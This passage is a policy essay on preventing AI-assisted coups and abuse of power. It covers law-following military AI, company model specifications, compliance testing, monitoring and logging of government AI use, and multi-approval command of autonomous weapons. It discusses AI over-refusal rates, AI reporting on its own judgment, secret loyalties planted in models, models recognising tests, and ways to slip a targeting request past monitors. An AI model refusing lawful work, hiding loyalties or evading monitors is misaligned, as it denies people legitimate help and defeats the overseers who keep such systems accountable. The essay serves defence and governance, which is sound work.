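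In a disputed succession, two people may both claim to be president, and each may order the army's AI systems to secure the capital and ignore the other. O'Keefe and his co-authors do not discuss this case. Instructing the systems to obey the law doesn't resolve the conflict, because who is lawfully president depends on a disputed vote count. OpenAI tells its models to default to inaction when two of its highest-level rules conflict. That is sensible for a chatbot, but if an army does nothing, whichever claimant has a few hundred armed supporters can take the capital.

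A better rule would probably have AI systems continue routine defense, refuse new orders from either side to use force at home, and accept the decision of a body named in advance about who holds office. The National Assembly's vote in Seoul was the right sort of signal because it was quick, public and easy to count. Plotters would still have a reason to capture or impersonate the named body, so the systems would need a secure way to recognize its decisions.

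Finally, the people seizing power may change the law. If a parliament surrounded by soldiers votes to give a general unlimited authority, a system that only checks the current statutes will obey him. Designers could have the system check whether lawmakers followed the constitution's procedure and voted freely. This would catch a decree from a general who had dissolved parliament, but it would miss democratic backsliding by lawful steps. Having the system predict how a court would rule doesn't help once the ruler has chosen the judges.

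Having AI systems follow the law as it stood when developers trained them would avoid that problem, but voters could then no longer change the rules the systems follow. One compromise would be for the systems to adopt most legal changes immediately, but to adopt changes to who commands armed force only after a court has reviewed them or an election has passed. Designers would still have to decide how much to slow democratic changes in order to stop undemocratic ones.

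### Objections and replies

Many critics worry first that an AI system would become a judge. OpenAI raises a version of this worry in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) to explain why it does not train models to obey only the instructions they consider good for society. It argues that doing so would make OpenAI the arbiter of morality over a very broad range of questions. Relying on the law narrows that range, but a designer must still choose, for example, whether the system reads statutes by their wording or their purpose. Supporters can reply that a system that refuses an order is less like a judge than like a soldier who does the same. The soldier has also formed a view of the law, and a court can later decide that he was wrong.

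The reply is weaker when millions of copies share one view. In Seoul some officers complied, some refused and some stalled, so no single reading of the law determined the outcome. If every machine runs the same model, a mistake in that model's reading is repeated on all of them. O'Keefe and his co-authors worry that one trial judge's decision could change the conduct of every law-following agent, and they suggest sending such disputes to panels of judges drawn at random from around the country. Forethought recommends that armies buy AI from several providers, which would also restore some variety in how the machines read the law.

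Refusing too much is the more immediate danger for an army. Suppose a military system receives ten million orders a year, ten of which would help someone seize power. It refuses 99 percent of those ten and wrongly refuses only one lawful order in 10,000. It would then make about 1,000 wrongful refusals a year and about ten correct ones, so about 99 percent of its refusals would be mistakes. Commanders would soon learn to override it, and they would have a reasonable case for doing so. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) add in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* that people resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic rules. The best response is to keep the list of forbidden acts short and send doubtful cases quickly to a person outside the chain of command. Narrow rules will miss subtler plots, but an army might keep them switched on.

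The most serious objection to law-following AI is that rulers can write the law to serve themselves. O'Keefe and his co-authors acknowledge that such AI could strengthen an autocracy by preventing acts of resistance or reporting dissidents. Part of the answer is to separate obeying the law from enforcing it, because a system that only refuses to commit crimes itself helps a dictator less than one that must also report crimes by others. A dictator who can't get law-following AI would presumably use human henchmen, who would treat dissidents no better. But if either kind of system replaces a policeman who used to ignore dissidents' offenses, they lose that protection. The proposal, which is a defense for countries whose laws still limit their rulers, has no remedy for this.

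### What Anthropic and OpenAI have written

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has the more explicit rule. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) reports that the company's January 2026 constitution directs Claude to refuse to help with "actions that would help concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic makes the request. The passage compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. Because the test is legitimacy, the rule could forbid helping with a lawful power grab that a law-following system would assist.

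The constitution also has a short list of absolute prohibitions, called hard constraints. Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI 'constitution'* (2026) highlights a ban on helping to "kill or disempower" humanity. Another hard constraint forbids helping any person or group to seize extreme and illegitimate control over a society, its military or its economy. A successful national coup might well count as such a seizure, but Claude would have to use its own judgment about smaller steps toward one.

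OpenAI's commitments are broader and less direct. The red lines in the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec* rule out the use of its models for persecution, mass surveillance, undermining human autonomy or "eroding participation in civic processes". They do not name coups, though a plotter would probably need to do several of these things. The red lines appear in an overview written mainly for human readers and are largely promises about what the company will allow. The most relevant rules addressed to the model itself ban detailed instructions for illicit or seriously harmful acts and political manipulation aimed at particular people or groups. These are "root" rules, which no message to the model can override.

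The duty to comply with applicable law ranks one level lower, at the "system" level. Users and outside developers cannot override it, but OpenAI can, by sending the model a system message. This matters for coups because a company's own leaders might attempt one, though the flexibility is harmless for most purposes. However, OpenAI makes compliance with local law subject to the red lines, so under the rules as written, a junta could not get help with persecution by legalizing it. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe updates to the document in December 2025 and August 2026, mostly about teenagers and factual accuracy. They list no change to the rules on power or law, though both updates included unspecified minor edits.

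Neither text clearly covers the models that matter most here, which are those built for militaries or used only inside the company. Anthropic wrote its constitution for mainline, general-access models and says that some specialized models do not fully fit it. According to Abiri, Anthropic told TIME that models for the American military would not necessarily be trained on the same document, which leaves contracts to set the limits. A research model used only inside the company is not a general-access model either. OpenAI applies its red lines to all deployments, which should include those for governments. But it notes that models without the usual restrictions are useful for safety testing, and it requires compliance with the full specification only from models it deploys publicly.

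A chief executive would use an internal AI research system to plant a secret loyalty in the next model. Forethought therefore asks developers to adopt a specific rule that AI systems doing AI research must refuse to insert secret loyalties or help anyone get around security.

Both companies can also rewrite their own rules. Klaassen and Schroeder (2026) object in *The Code Is Not the Law* that calling such a document a constitution obscures who has the power to shape the AI's behavior. Abiri points out that Anthropic had already tried an alternative in 2023, when it invited about 1,000 Americans to propose principles. The resulting text overlapped with the company's own by only about half. Public authorship would give a rule against power grabs more authority, but a chief executive who controlled the training process could still leave the rule out.

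### Testing whether models comply

In March 2026 OpenAI released Model Spec Evals, a suite of scenarios for testing whether models follow its Model Spec. The suite covers as many of the document's statements as possible, with a few examples each. OpenAI scored several generations of its models and reported broad improvement over time, though it attributes a small part of the gain to judging older models by newer rules. It reports the results by section of the document and gives no separate figure for requests to help someone seize power. With so few examples per statement, the suite could reveal a model that ignores a rule completely, but it could easily miss one that breaks the rule only when the request comes from a president or is split into 20 innocent-looking pieces.

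LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks, measures how well models understand the law. GPT-4 applied rules to facts correctly 82.2 percent of the time, while language models recalled the right rule only 59.2 percent of the time, according to O'Keefe and his co-authors. Those figures are old. By 2025, GPT-5 scored almost 20 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on the same benchmark, and OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades on law school exams, according to O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues. The objection that models don't know enough law for the proposal to work is therefore getting weaker. But knowing the law is no evidence that a model would refuse to help someone seize power, since an effective accomplice would need to know it too.

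A useful test would present pairs of orders that differ in one legally important fact. For example, the president might send troops to protect a legislature in one version and to stop it from voting in the other. The tester would count how often the model wrongly complies and how often it wrongly refuses, then repeat each pair with the order from a general, a minister and the developer's chief executive. Some trials should split the plan among several copies of the model, so that no copy receives all of it.

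Even a well-designed test may not predict how a model will behave outside it. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues warn that benchmarks can leak into training data and may not resemble real use, and there are no real AI-enabled coups to base them on. Kolt and colleagues cite evidence that some models recognize when someone is testing them. A model trained to hide its loyalty would be even harder to test.

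### Published rules and AI that reports

Forethought wants researchers to write model specifications for government use, work through many borderline cases, and win broad public support for a minimum set of limits. It considers this practical now because companies are already writing specifications and governments are already buying the systems. O'Keefe and his colleagues suggest a modest legal requirement that private developers disclose which laws their agents are instructed to follow and how reliably the agents follow them. The same requirement could apply to government models.

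Publishing an AI system's rules would let outsiders find dangerous ambiguities before a crisis. Anyone reading the rules for the military robots in Forethought's scenario could have asked whether the law or the head of state came first. But a plotter or a foreign army could also use a detailed list of borderline cases to learn what the system will and won't do. A government could reasonably keep tactical rules secret while publishing who may give orders, what the system must refuse to do at home, and who can change those rules. The published rules protect citizens and reveal little about how the army fights.

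Refusal alone may not stop a plot, since the plotter can rephrase the order or try another system without anyone else finding out. Reporting the order could alert others. Singh's account of coups implies that plotters succeed partly by convincing each officer that the others have already agreed, and prompt news of a refusal would undermine that belief. Forethought proposes automatically flagging suspicious AI behavior to an oversight body, such as a congressional committee or the secret court that reviews American surveillance requests. It also proposes requiring comprehensive logs of government AI use and treating them as federal records.

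OpenAI's root rules bar a model from acting as an enforcer of law or morality, for example by whistleblowing. Instead, OpenAI monitors use automatically, has people review possible violations, and may refer cases to the police if they involve an imminent threat of serious physical harm or another severe risk to public safety. A separate monitor that alerts a designated office is safer than a model that decides for itself whom to contact, because people can set the monitor's threshold, check its evidence and limit who sees the result. In government, though, a monitor works only if the people under suspicion can't switch it off or read the alerts first.

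Either version could do damage. A model often sees only a fragment of a situation, so it could mistake a military exercise or a novelist's research for a conspiracy. At the error rate in the earlier example, an oversight committee would receive about 1,000 false reports a year, some containing military secrets. Someone could also forge messages to make a system accuse an innocent rival. A president might even use a machine-generated warning that the legislature was plotting against him as a pretext for acting against it.

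An autocrat could abuse the same reporting channel by redefining what counts as suspicious. To limit that risk, a government could restrict reports to a few acts, such as using force against a legislature or secretly altering an AI system's loyalties, and send each report to at least two independent bodies. Human investigators should check the evidence before anyone acts on it, though in a coup that lasts six hours they would have to do so very quickly.

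## Rules and oversight for AI in civilian government and surveillance

Reporting a suspicious order helps only if someone outside the chain of command can act on the report. There is usually more time to act when civilian agencies are misused than during a six-hour coup, because tax audits, prosecutions and surveillance take months to weaken an opposition. But few rules on how American agencies use AI address this danger, and a president acting alone can cancel most of them.

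### What automation removes

In 1972 John Dean, President Nixon's counsel, gave the head of the Internal Revenue Service, Johnnie Walters, a list of political opponents to investigate. Walters took the list to the Treasury secretary, who told him to do nothing. Walters locked it in a safe and gave it to a congressional committee the next year. An AI system in Walters's place would have needed a reason to refuse Dean's request.

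Officials can check a leader by refusing or delaying orders. Forethought identifies another check, which is that a large bureaucracy slows a leader down even if every official is willing to cooperate. Auditing thousands of people takes staff, office space and years of work, all of which the leader has to divert from other uses.

Friction also makes refusal more likely, because a slow job needs many people. Suppose a president wants 10,000 audits that take 40 hours each, which is a year's work for 200 people. If each person has a 1 percent chance of telling an outsider, and they decide independently, the chance that nobody does is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 percent. If AI does the work and only five people know about it, that chance rises to 95 percent. These numbers are invented, and real officials do not decide independently, since a few public dismissals can frighten a whole agency at once, but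 secrecy still becomes much easier when fewer people are involved.

Governments have good reasons to remove friction, because it also delays pensions and disaster relief. Forethought accepts that some safeguards would slow AI adoption and leave a democracy weaker against foreign rivals, so it prefers safeguards that reduce capability only slightly.

### What binds American agencies today

Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed in July 2025, requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, budget director Vought (2025) told agencies to write both principles into their contracts and be ready to end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The Department of Energy (2026) issued its own instructions in May.

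The neutrality rule does little to stop a partisan government, because it restrains developers rather than officials. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them. An official who tells a model to list the president's critics has asked for such a judgment, so the model can comply and still count as neutral. Vought also exempts national-security systems, though he encourages agencies to apply the principles there where practicable. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* that a presidential memo in June urged those agencies to move faster on AI.

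The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, has since softened the language in a new contract clause that took effect on 19 October 2026. The clause omits an earlier ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments and asks vendors for "reasonable efforts" toward factual accuracy, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). Vendors must tell the government within seven days about a change that materially weakens a model's guardrails. That would expose a careless vendor, but it would not help if the agency itself requested the change. The clause also overrides conflicting terms of service, as the law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, so a vendor's standard ban on some use might not hold against a federal customer.

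Two April 2025 memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) cover agencies' use and purchase of AI. The memo on use tells agencies to protect civil rights, civil liberties and privacy. It sets stricter requirements, including testing and human oversight, for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies largely decide for themselves which systems qualify. In August 2026 the government's personnel office concluded that AI for evaluating job applicants probably does not, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). Looser requirements may be reasonable for a tool that sorts forms, but they could help a leader who wants to fill an agency with loyalists.

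Records law is older and harder to remove. The Federal Records Act requires agencies to document their decisions and preserve the evidence, but the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* concludes that using AI does not by itself create a record. A prompt probably counts as a record if an agency saves it in its own system and someone circulates it or uses it for official business. A log that an employee keeps only to refresh their memory probably does not, and some products let employees turn the log off. Text stored only on a vendor's servers may not count either. *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026) reported in August that each agency has the main responsibility for deciding what counts. More than 3.4 million people across the government were using AI by May, so agencies make many of these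 decisions.

| Rule | Legal form | Can a president revoke it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Truth-seeking and neutral AI | Executive order | Yes |
| AI use, AI purchasing, and contract terms on neutrality | Budget-office memoranda | Yes, through the budget office; the neutrality memo lapses in December 2027 unless the director extends it |
| GSA contract clause | Temporary departure from purchasing regulations | Yes, through GSA, though signed contracts would need amending |
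| What counts as an AI record | National Archives guidance | Yes, through the Archivist, whom a president can dismiss |
| Duty to keep federal records | Statute | No, only Congress can |

This has already happened once. At the start of his second term, Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI, and within three months his budget office replaced the memoranda that followed from it. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* found that the new memo on agencies' use of AI gave similar guidance to the old one, so a rule that is easy to revoke can still survive a change of party, though it is unlikely to survive a president who wants to break it.

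### Europe's choice and its exemption

The European Union's AI Act is legislation that binds all member states, and no prime minister can repeal it. It bans some uses of AI, including social scoring and predicting that someone will commit a crime based on a personality profile alone. It also lists high-risk uses, including policing, welfare decisions, border control and the courts. These uses will require logs, human oversight and registration of the system, but the requirements do not apply yet.

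The Act does not cover AI used exclusively for military, defense or national-security purposes, whoever operates it. Because of the word "exclusively", a system that an intelligence service shares with the ordinary police is still covered when the police use it. However, a government that wanted to watch its opposition could buy a separate system and call the opposition a security threat. Its own constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights would still apply, but the victims would have to find out about the surveillance and sue. The Act also has gaps outside national security. Its preamble excludes AI for administrative tax proceedings from the high-risk category for law enforcement, and member states decide to what extent their own public bodies can be fined.

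Europe's rules are therefore more durable than the American ones, but both leave out the agencies with the greatest surveillance powers.

### Surveillance and purchased data

Governments collect more data than their staff can examine, which has protected people whom no one had a particular reason to watch. In a hypothetical case where analysts are paid $60 an hour and spend half an hour a day reviewing each person's messages, movements and contacts, watching 100,000 people would cost $3 million a day, or about $1.1 billion a year. It would also require thousands of analysts, who might object. If an AI system did each daily review for 10 cents, the cost would be less than $4 million a year. Longview Philanthropy thinks that near-ubiquitous surveillance may already be achievable in advanced economies.

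According to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), AI can draw inferences from scattered data and combine them into a detailed profile of a person no one had suspected of anything. The Department of Homeland Security has spent millions of dollars on tools from Palantir and Babel Street that combine social-media monitoring with visa records to produce automated threat assessments of foreigners, and much the same technique could be used on citizens.

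The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police generally need a warrant to obtain a person's location history from a phone company. Agencies can avoid this requirement by buying the data from a broker, a company that gathers and resells personal information. According to the Congressional Record (2026), a senator said on 16 April 2026 that FBI director Kash Patel had confirmed that the bureau buys Americans' location data. The senator also named two immigration agencies and the Pentagon as able to do so. A leader could use such data to learn who attended a protest, which official met a journalist and where a judge sleeps.

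Congress nearly banned these purchases in 2024. The House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act and the Senate voted on the same reform as an amendment to a surveillance bill, according to a coalition letter published by Demand Progress (2026), but the ban did not become law. In 2026 reformers tied the ban to the renewal of Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad, including their messages with Americans, without individual warrants. Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center, testified that the government made more than 13,000 known searches of this material for Americans' information in 2024, and that the true number may be much higher because the FBI had not tracked all of its searches.

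Courts disagree about whether those searches need a warrant. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* reports that rulings by an appeals court in 2019 and a trial judge in 2024 support requiring one, but that the special court that oversees foreign-intelligence surveillance has rejected the idea. A warrant requirement failed in the House in 2024 on a 212–212 tie, according to POGO's *FISA reform needs to happen now*.

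Two bipartisan bills would address both problems. One is the SAFE Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Mike Lee. The other, led by Senator Ron Wyden, would renew Section 702 for four years, require warrants except in emergencies, and ban the data purchases. Its sponsors describe the ban slightly differently. The relevant heading in *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* (2026), from Senator Wyden's office, refers to federal law enforcement, while a summary from Representative Lofgren's office refers to the whole federal government. A ban that covered only law enforcement might let a benefits or personnel agency buy the same data.

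Neither bill had become law by 19 August, when EPIC (2026), a privacy group, joined another coalition letter asking Congress to close both loopholes. By then Congress had also failed to renew Section 702 on schedule. CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026) reported that a vote to advance an extension failed in the Senate on 5 June, with seven Republicans joining the Democrats. Six days later the House also failed to pass a short extension, which all but ensured a lapse, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026). A lapse would not stop agencies from buying data, because ending those purchases requires amending other laws, chiefly the Electronic Communications Privacy Act. The purchases therefore remained legal, and reformers lost the deadline they had hoped would force a vote.

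A ban would take away a quick way for investigators to find a kidnapper, while foreign governments and private buyers, including a friend of the president, could still buy from the same brokers. Courts could enforce the ban by excluding illegally bought evidence from trials, but that would not deter an agency that wants to map the opposition and never plans to go to trial.

### Six proposals for oversight

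Forethought and Longview propose adding rules that cover officials as well as vendors, and giving Congress and the courts ways to detect violations. Most of these changes need legislation, which requires either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto. Forethought suggests including them in the annual defense and intelligence bills, because Congress has to pass those. The fight over Section 702 shows that even urgent surveillance bills can stall.

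Forethought proposes that government AI should not serve partisan interests or consolidate the power of ruling officials. A statute could apply this rule to the person instructing the AI, which the current executive order does not do. But almost everything a government does helps or hurts some party, so a broad ban could stop a president from using AI to draft a speech supporting his own tax cut. It would be easier to apply a narrower ban, such as one forbidding officials to use AI to select people for investigation, punishment or benefits because of their political views. Inspectors general could investigate violations, and Congress could let the people selected sue, though they would first have to learn that they had been selected for their views.

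To make logs comprehensive, Congress could declare prompts, outputs and the actions of AI agents to be federal records, so that agencies no longer decide case by case what counts as one. If 3.4 million users each sent 20 prompts on 250 working days, the government would produce 17 billion entries a year. At 10 kilobytes each, they would fill about 170 terabytes, which is cheap to store. The greater problem is that the archive would be a surveillance tool, full of citizens' private details and officials' half-formed thoughts. Longview therefore wants limits on what anyone may use the logs for, and judges to control access. The National Archives would set the retention rules, but it has little power to punish an agency that deletes records, so a copy should be kept outside the agency's control. Forethought notes that government contracts often require vendors to retain no data, so the vendor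 can't be relied on to hold that copy.

Forethought argues that AI could be easier to audit than people because it writes out its reasoning and creates records automatically. These records would help catch an official who typed an unlawful order. They are weaker evidence about the system's own motives, because a model's written reasoning may not be what produced its answer.

People still have to read the logs, and automatic flags are meant to direct them to the entries that matter. If a monitor flagged one entry in a million, the 17 billion entries would yield 17,000 flags a year. At an hour per flag, nine people could check them. If it flagged one in 10,000, checking them would take 850 people, and the office would probably stop reading carefully. It also matters who receives the flags. A congressional committee can issue subpoenas and hold hearings, but a majority from the president's party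 may prefer not to. Judges are better insulated from politics, but American courts only decide cases that someone brings, so a lawyer must have a duty to pursue any flag sent to a court.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits agencies for Congress and does not take orders from the president. It can demand documents and sue an agency that withholds them, but not over activities the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. Forethought wants the GAO to have more capacity to audit AI in national security. Congress would have to pay for engineers with security clearances, and could narrow the exception so that a court settles disputes over access. The auditors could then test a deployed model and compare its instructions with what the agency had told Congress. A team with access to AI systems across the intelligence services would attract foreign spies,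 which is an argument for keeping it small.

Human whistleblowers can explain what a log leaves out. An intelligence employee who wants to bring an urgent concern to Congress normally has to start with an inspector general, and must notify the agency's head before approaching a committee directly. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence held back a complaint about President Trump's call with the president of Ukraine for several weeks, although the inspector general had judged it credible and urgent. Forethought's reform would let such employees talk to Congress. For this to work, they would probably also need the right to sue over retaliation, which they mostly lack today. More people would handle secrets, and some complaints would be mistaken or malicious, so it makes sense to limit the direct route to committee members and staff with clearances. The protection matters most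 while an agency is still automating, when many of the people who could object still work there. Afterwards it would mainly cover the engineers who configure the systems.

Legislators and judges also need to understand what they are overseeing. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which advised members on science, in 1995. Forethought proposes reviving it, placing technical experts in congressional offices through fellowships, training judges and building AI tools for both branches. With its own tools, a committee could search a million log entries instead of reading the 50 that an agency chose to send. These measures are probably the cheapest of the proposals and the least dependent on the president's cooperation, because Congress and the courts largely control their own staff and methods. The main risk is that Congress and the courts would rely on the same few vendors as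 the agencies they check. Nobody could force a committee to use the tools, and a well-informed majority may still decline to confront a president of its own party.

### An order to audit the president's critics

Suppose the IRS has an AI agent that chooses tax returns for audit. A White House aide wants it to list 1,000 prominent critics of the president and put their returns at the front of the queue.

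If the aide asks an IRS official to do this, a strong rule already applies. Federal tax law makes it a crime for the president, the vice president, their staff or most cabinet members to ask an IRS employee to start or stop an audit of a particular taxpayer. An employee who receives such a request must report it to the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration. Congress passed this law in 1998, and a president can't revoke it, but he can dismiss the inspector general or pardon the aide.

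The outcome is less certain if the aide has a login and types the request himself. The law prohibits requests to an "officer or employee" of the IRS, and an AI agent is neither. A prosecutor could argue that the aide was indirectly asking the staff who run the system, and might win. But no employee would have received the request, so nobody would have a duty to report it.

The other current rules would not fill this gap. The neutrality rules allow AI to supply a partisan list to a user who asks for one. The agent might count as high-impact, since an audit can seriously affect someone's rights, but testing it before deployment would not reveal what an aide will later ask it to do. The required human overseer could be the aide's ally. The prompt should be a federal record if the agency saves it and uses it for official business, but preserving it would not alert anyone. A journalist might request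 it years later, but only if she knew it existed.

Law-following AI might refuse an order to make a partisan selection if its designers had told it to treat requests made to it as if they were made to an employee. A ban on partisan selection would make the order unlawful whoever received it. Mandatory logs would preserve the order, and a monitor could flag it to the inspector general and a congressional committee the same day.

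A more careful aide might ask the agent, without mentioning critics, to prioritize people who give to certain charities and own certain kinds of business, after learning from purchased data that many critics do both. No single prompt would look partisan, so the monitor would probably miss the targeting. GAO could still find the pattern in the results. If the IRS audits 1 percent of comparable taxpayers, about ten of the 1,000 critics should face an audit in a normal year, with a standard deviation of about three. Chance would seldom produce twenty audits, which is more than three standard deviations above the expected number. GAO would need a list of critics to run this test. A government office should not compile one from private files, but GAO could use the signatories of a public letter.

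A 1998 law bars the president and certain other executive branch officials from asking IRS employees to start or stop an audit of a particular taxpayer. Congress could extend the law to requests made to software and require the system to send a copy of each request to the inspector general and the congressional tax committee. When the Nixon White House gave IRS commissioner Johnnie Walters a list of political enemies to investigate in 1972, he locked it in his safe, and Congress didn't receive it until about ten months later.

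## Rules for military AI and the limits companies set on its use

Rules on military AI matter more than rules on civilian AI because military misuse can be harder to undo. An agency can reverse a partisan audit months later, but a plotter who seizes the capital overnight may also control the people who would have investigated him. Yet there are fewer rules on military AI, and most of them cover the use of weapons against an enemy rather than a commander's use of them against his own government.

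### Fewer people commanding more force

Making autonomous weapons more accurate would do little to prevent a coup, because plotters could still blockade a parliament with drones that never mistake civilians for soldiers.

An infantry brigade of 4,000 soldiers has hundreds of officers and sergeants who pass orders down, and any of them can stall, as several officers did in Seoul. If 20 people at consoles directed an equally strong force of robots, a plotter would have to win over or replace only those 20. If every console ran through one system, he might need only its administrator. Longview Philanthropy calls such control systems new single points of failure, because an enemy could disable or capture them and an insider with privileged access could misuse them. The robots might also obey one commander over the law, either openly or through a hidden loyalty.

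Military AI could enable a coup long before an army is fully automated. Forethought observes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. The danger therefore depends on how much force one person directs compared with the forces that could reach the capital in time to stop a coup. A small drone unit near the seat of government may be more dangerous than a large one overseas.

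### The rules in force

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if the military need is urgent. These requirements guard against a weapon that malfunctions or that nobody is supervising, but not against a supervisor who is taking part in a coup.

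Forethought points out that the Pentagon could rescind the directive at any time. It adds that no rules specifically cover general-purpose AI systems in the military, although these systems might eventually command battalions or run large cyberattacks.

Congress could put stronger rules into the annual National Defense Authorization Act, but on autonomous weapons it has mostly asked for information. The act for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to tell the defense committees within 30 days if it changes its directive on these weapons. The act for 2025 requires regular reports on the autonomous weapons that the Pentagon approves and deploys, and the act for 2026 also requires it to report waivers. Congress could learn from these reports that the safeguards are weakening, but a coup could be over well before a 30-day deadline.

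Older laws on using the military at home come closest to addressing coups. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the armed forces to enforce the law unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. The Act applies to whoever uses "any part" of the Army, which probably includes its robots, whereas the ban on ordering tax audits may not cover a request made to software. The main exception is the Insurrection Act, which lets a president send troops if he considers that a rebellion or obstruction makes it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts. Judges have traditionally given presidents wide latitude in that decision. Even when an order is clearly illegal, enforcing the law depends on someone refusing the order or prosecuting those responsible afterwards.

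Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at UN meetings in Geneva since 2014 but have not produced a treaty. They have disagreed over whether any rules should be legally binding, and the United States has generally preferred nonbinding commitments. A treaty might restrict which weapons a coup plotter could buy, but the plotter might lead the government responsible for enforcing it.

The Pentagon is bringing its scattered drone programs together. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command, according to Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a 30 November memo that sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating under a single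 four-star headquarters. The Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January. Creating the command requires legislation, but if none is passed, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo.

The command's stated mission is to build and sustain cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers, with no mention of domestic use. The command may not direct every drone in the field, but a single headquarters would still have a great deal of influence over how the robot force is designed and trained. That could help someone plotting a coup, but it would also give Congress one place to impose limits. Under the memo, officials must confer with Congress by 31 December about the powers the new command wants, so lawmakers could ask for safeguards in return.

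### Dividing command of autonomous forces

Forethought proposes that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Designers could enforce this cap by giving each group of machines its own cryptographic keys, so that one commander's orders would not work on another's machines. The cap is hardest to apply to a president, who can send the same order to ten commanders who are each within the limit. In that case, the cap helps only if enough of the commanders refuse. The cap also fails if someone corrupts software that all the groups share, which is a reason to buy from several suppliers.

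Requiring several people to approve an order addresses the president's position more directly. Suppose three people must approve, and each has a 0.2 probability of approving an unlawful order. If they decide independently, the probability that all three approve it is 0.2³ = 0.008.

If one leader can choose the approvers, that protection largely disappears. If he can pick any three of 20 eligible officers and knows how each would respond, he has about a 79 percent chance of finding three who would go along. He could also dismiss people until he finds someone willing. In October 1973, the attorney general and his deputy both left office rather than carry out President Nixon's order to fire the special prosecutor investigating him, but the next official in line carried it out.

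Even without a purge, one false intelligence briefing could persuade all three approvers. If there is a 10 percent chance of that, and they otherwise decide independently, the chance of approval rises from 0.8 to about 10.7 percent. To keep approvers independent, different people should appoint them, and they should serve fixed terms and have separate sources of information. Congress probably couldn't give its own members a vote on each operation, because the Supreme Court struck down legislative vetoes of executive action in 1983.

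More approvers also mean more chances to block an order that the country needs. In the table below, each approver has a 0.05 probability of wrongly refusing a lawful order or being unreachable. The other assumptions are the same as in the first example.

| Approvals required | Unlawful order goes through | Lawful order fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 of 3 | 10.4% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.8% | 14.3% |
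| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 2.3% |

Requiring four approvals out of five stops slightly more unlawful orders than requiring three out of three, and blocks only about a sixth as many lawful ones. A larger panel that allows one dissenter therefore looks better than a smaller one that must be unanimous, provided its members are independent.

Geographic limits, or geofencing, would prevent a weapon from working in certain places, such as near the legislature, unless authorized people unlocked it. This could help prevent coups because plotters usually have to act near the seat of government, and it would leave most foreign operations unaffected. But a capital needs air defenses, so the rule would have to exempt weapons that can hit only aircraft and missiles. A plotter could also feed a robot false coordinates so that it acted as if it were abroad, and an enemy could use the same trick to shut down a force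 in battle. Anyone who can edit the map can remove the limit, so changing the map should require as many approvals as the order itself.

Congress could also require a judge's approval before anyone uses autonomous force at home, much as police need a warrant for a search. American surveillance law lets the government start wiretapping in an emergency and apply to a court within seven days. A judge can end a wiretap at that point, but a ruling after an assault on a legislature would come too late. Requiring prior approval would therefore take judges on call at all hours, preferably chosen by lot so that a plotter could not know whom to pressure, and machines that would not operate without the judge's code. The judge might still defer to a president who cited national security.

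All these measures take time, and some tasks can't wait. A ship under missile attack has seconds to respond, so it shouldn't need a vote before defending itself, but a decision to send armed robots into the capital can usually wait an hour. Delay can also weaken deterrence, because an enemy who knows that a response needs four approvals may strike first or try to kill the approvers. American nuclear forces have a two-person rule that protects against a rogue launch crew, but it doesn't constrain the president, who can order a launch without anyone else's approval.

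Limiting the rules to force used at home would preserve most of a country's deterrence. But a leader may try to avoid them by calling his domestic opponents foreign agents. Yoon justified martial law partly by citing a threat from "pro-North Korean" forces. The rules should therefore depend on where the machines operate, not on whom the leader says he is fighting.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

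With so few public rules, private contracts have set some of the limits. Anthropic's terms for the military banned two uses of its Claude models: mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts how those terms led to a break between Anthropic and the Pentagon. While the terms were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

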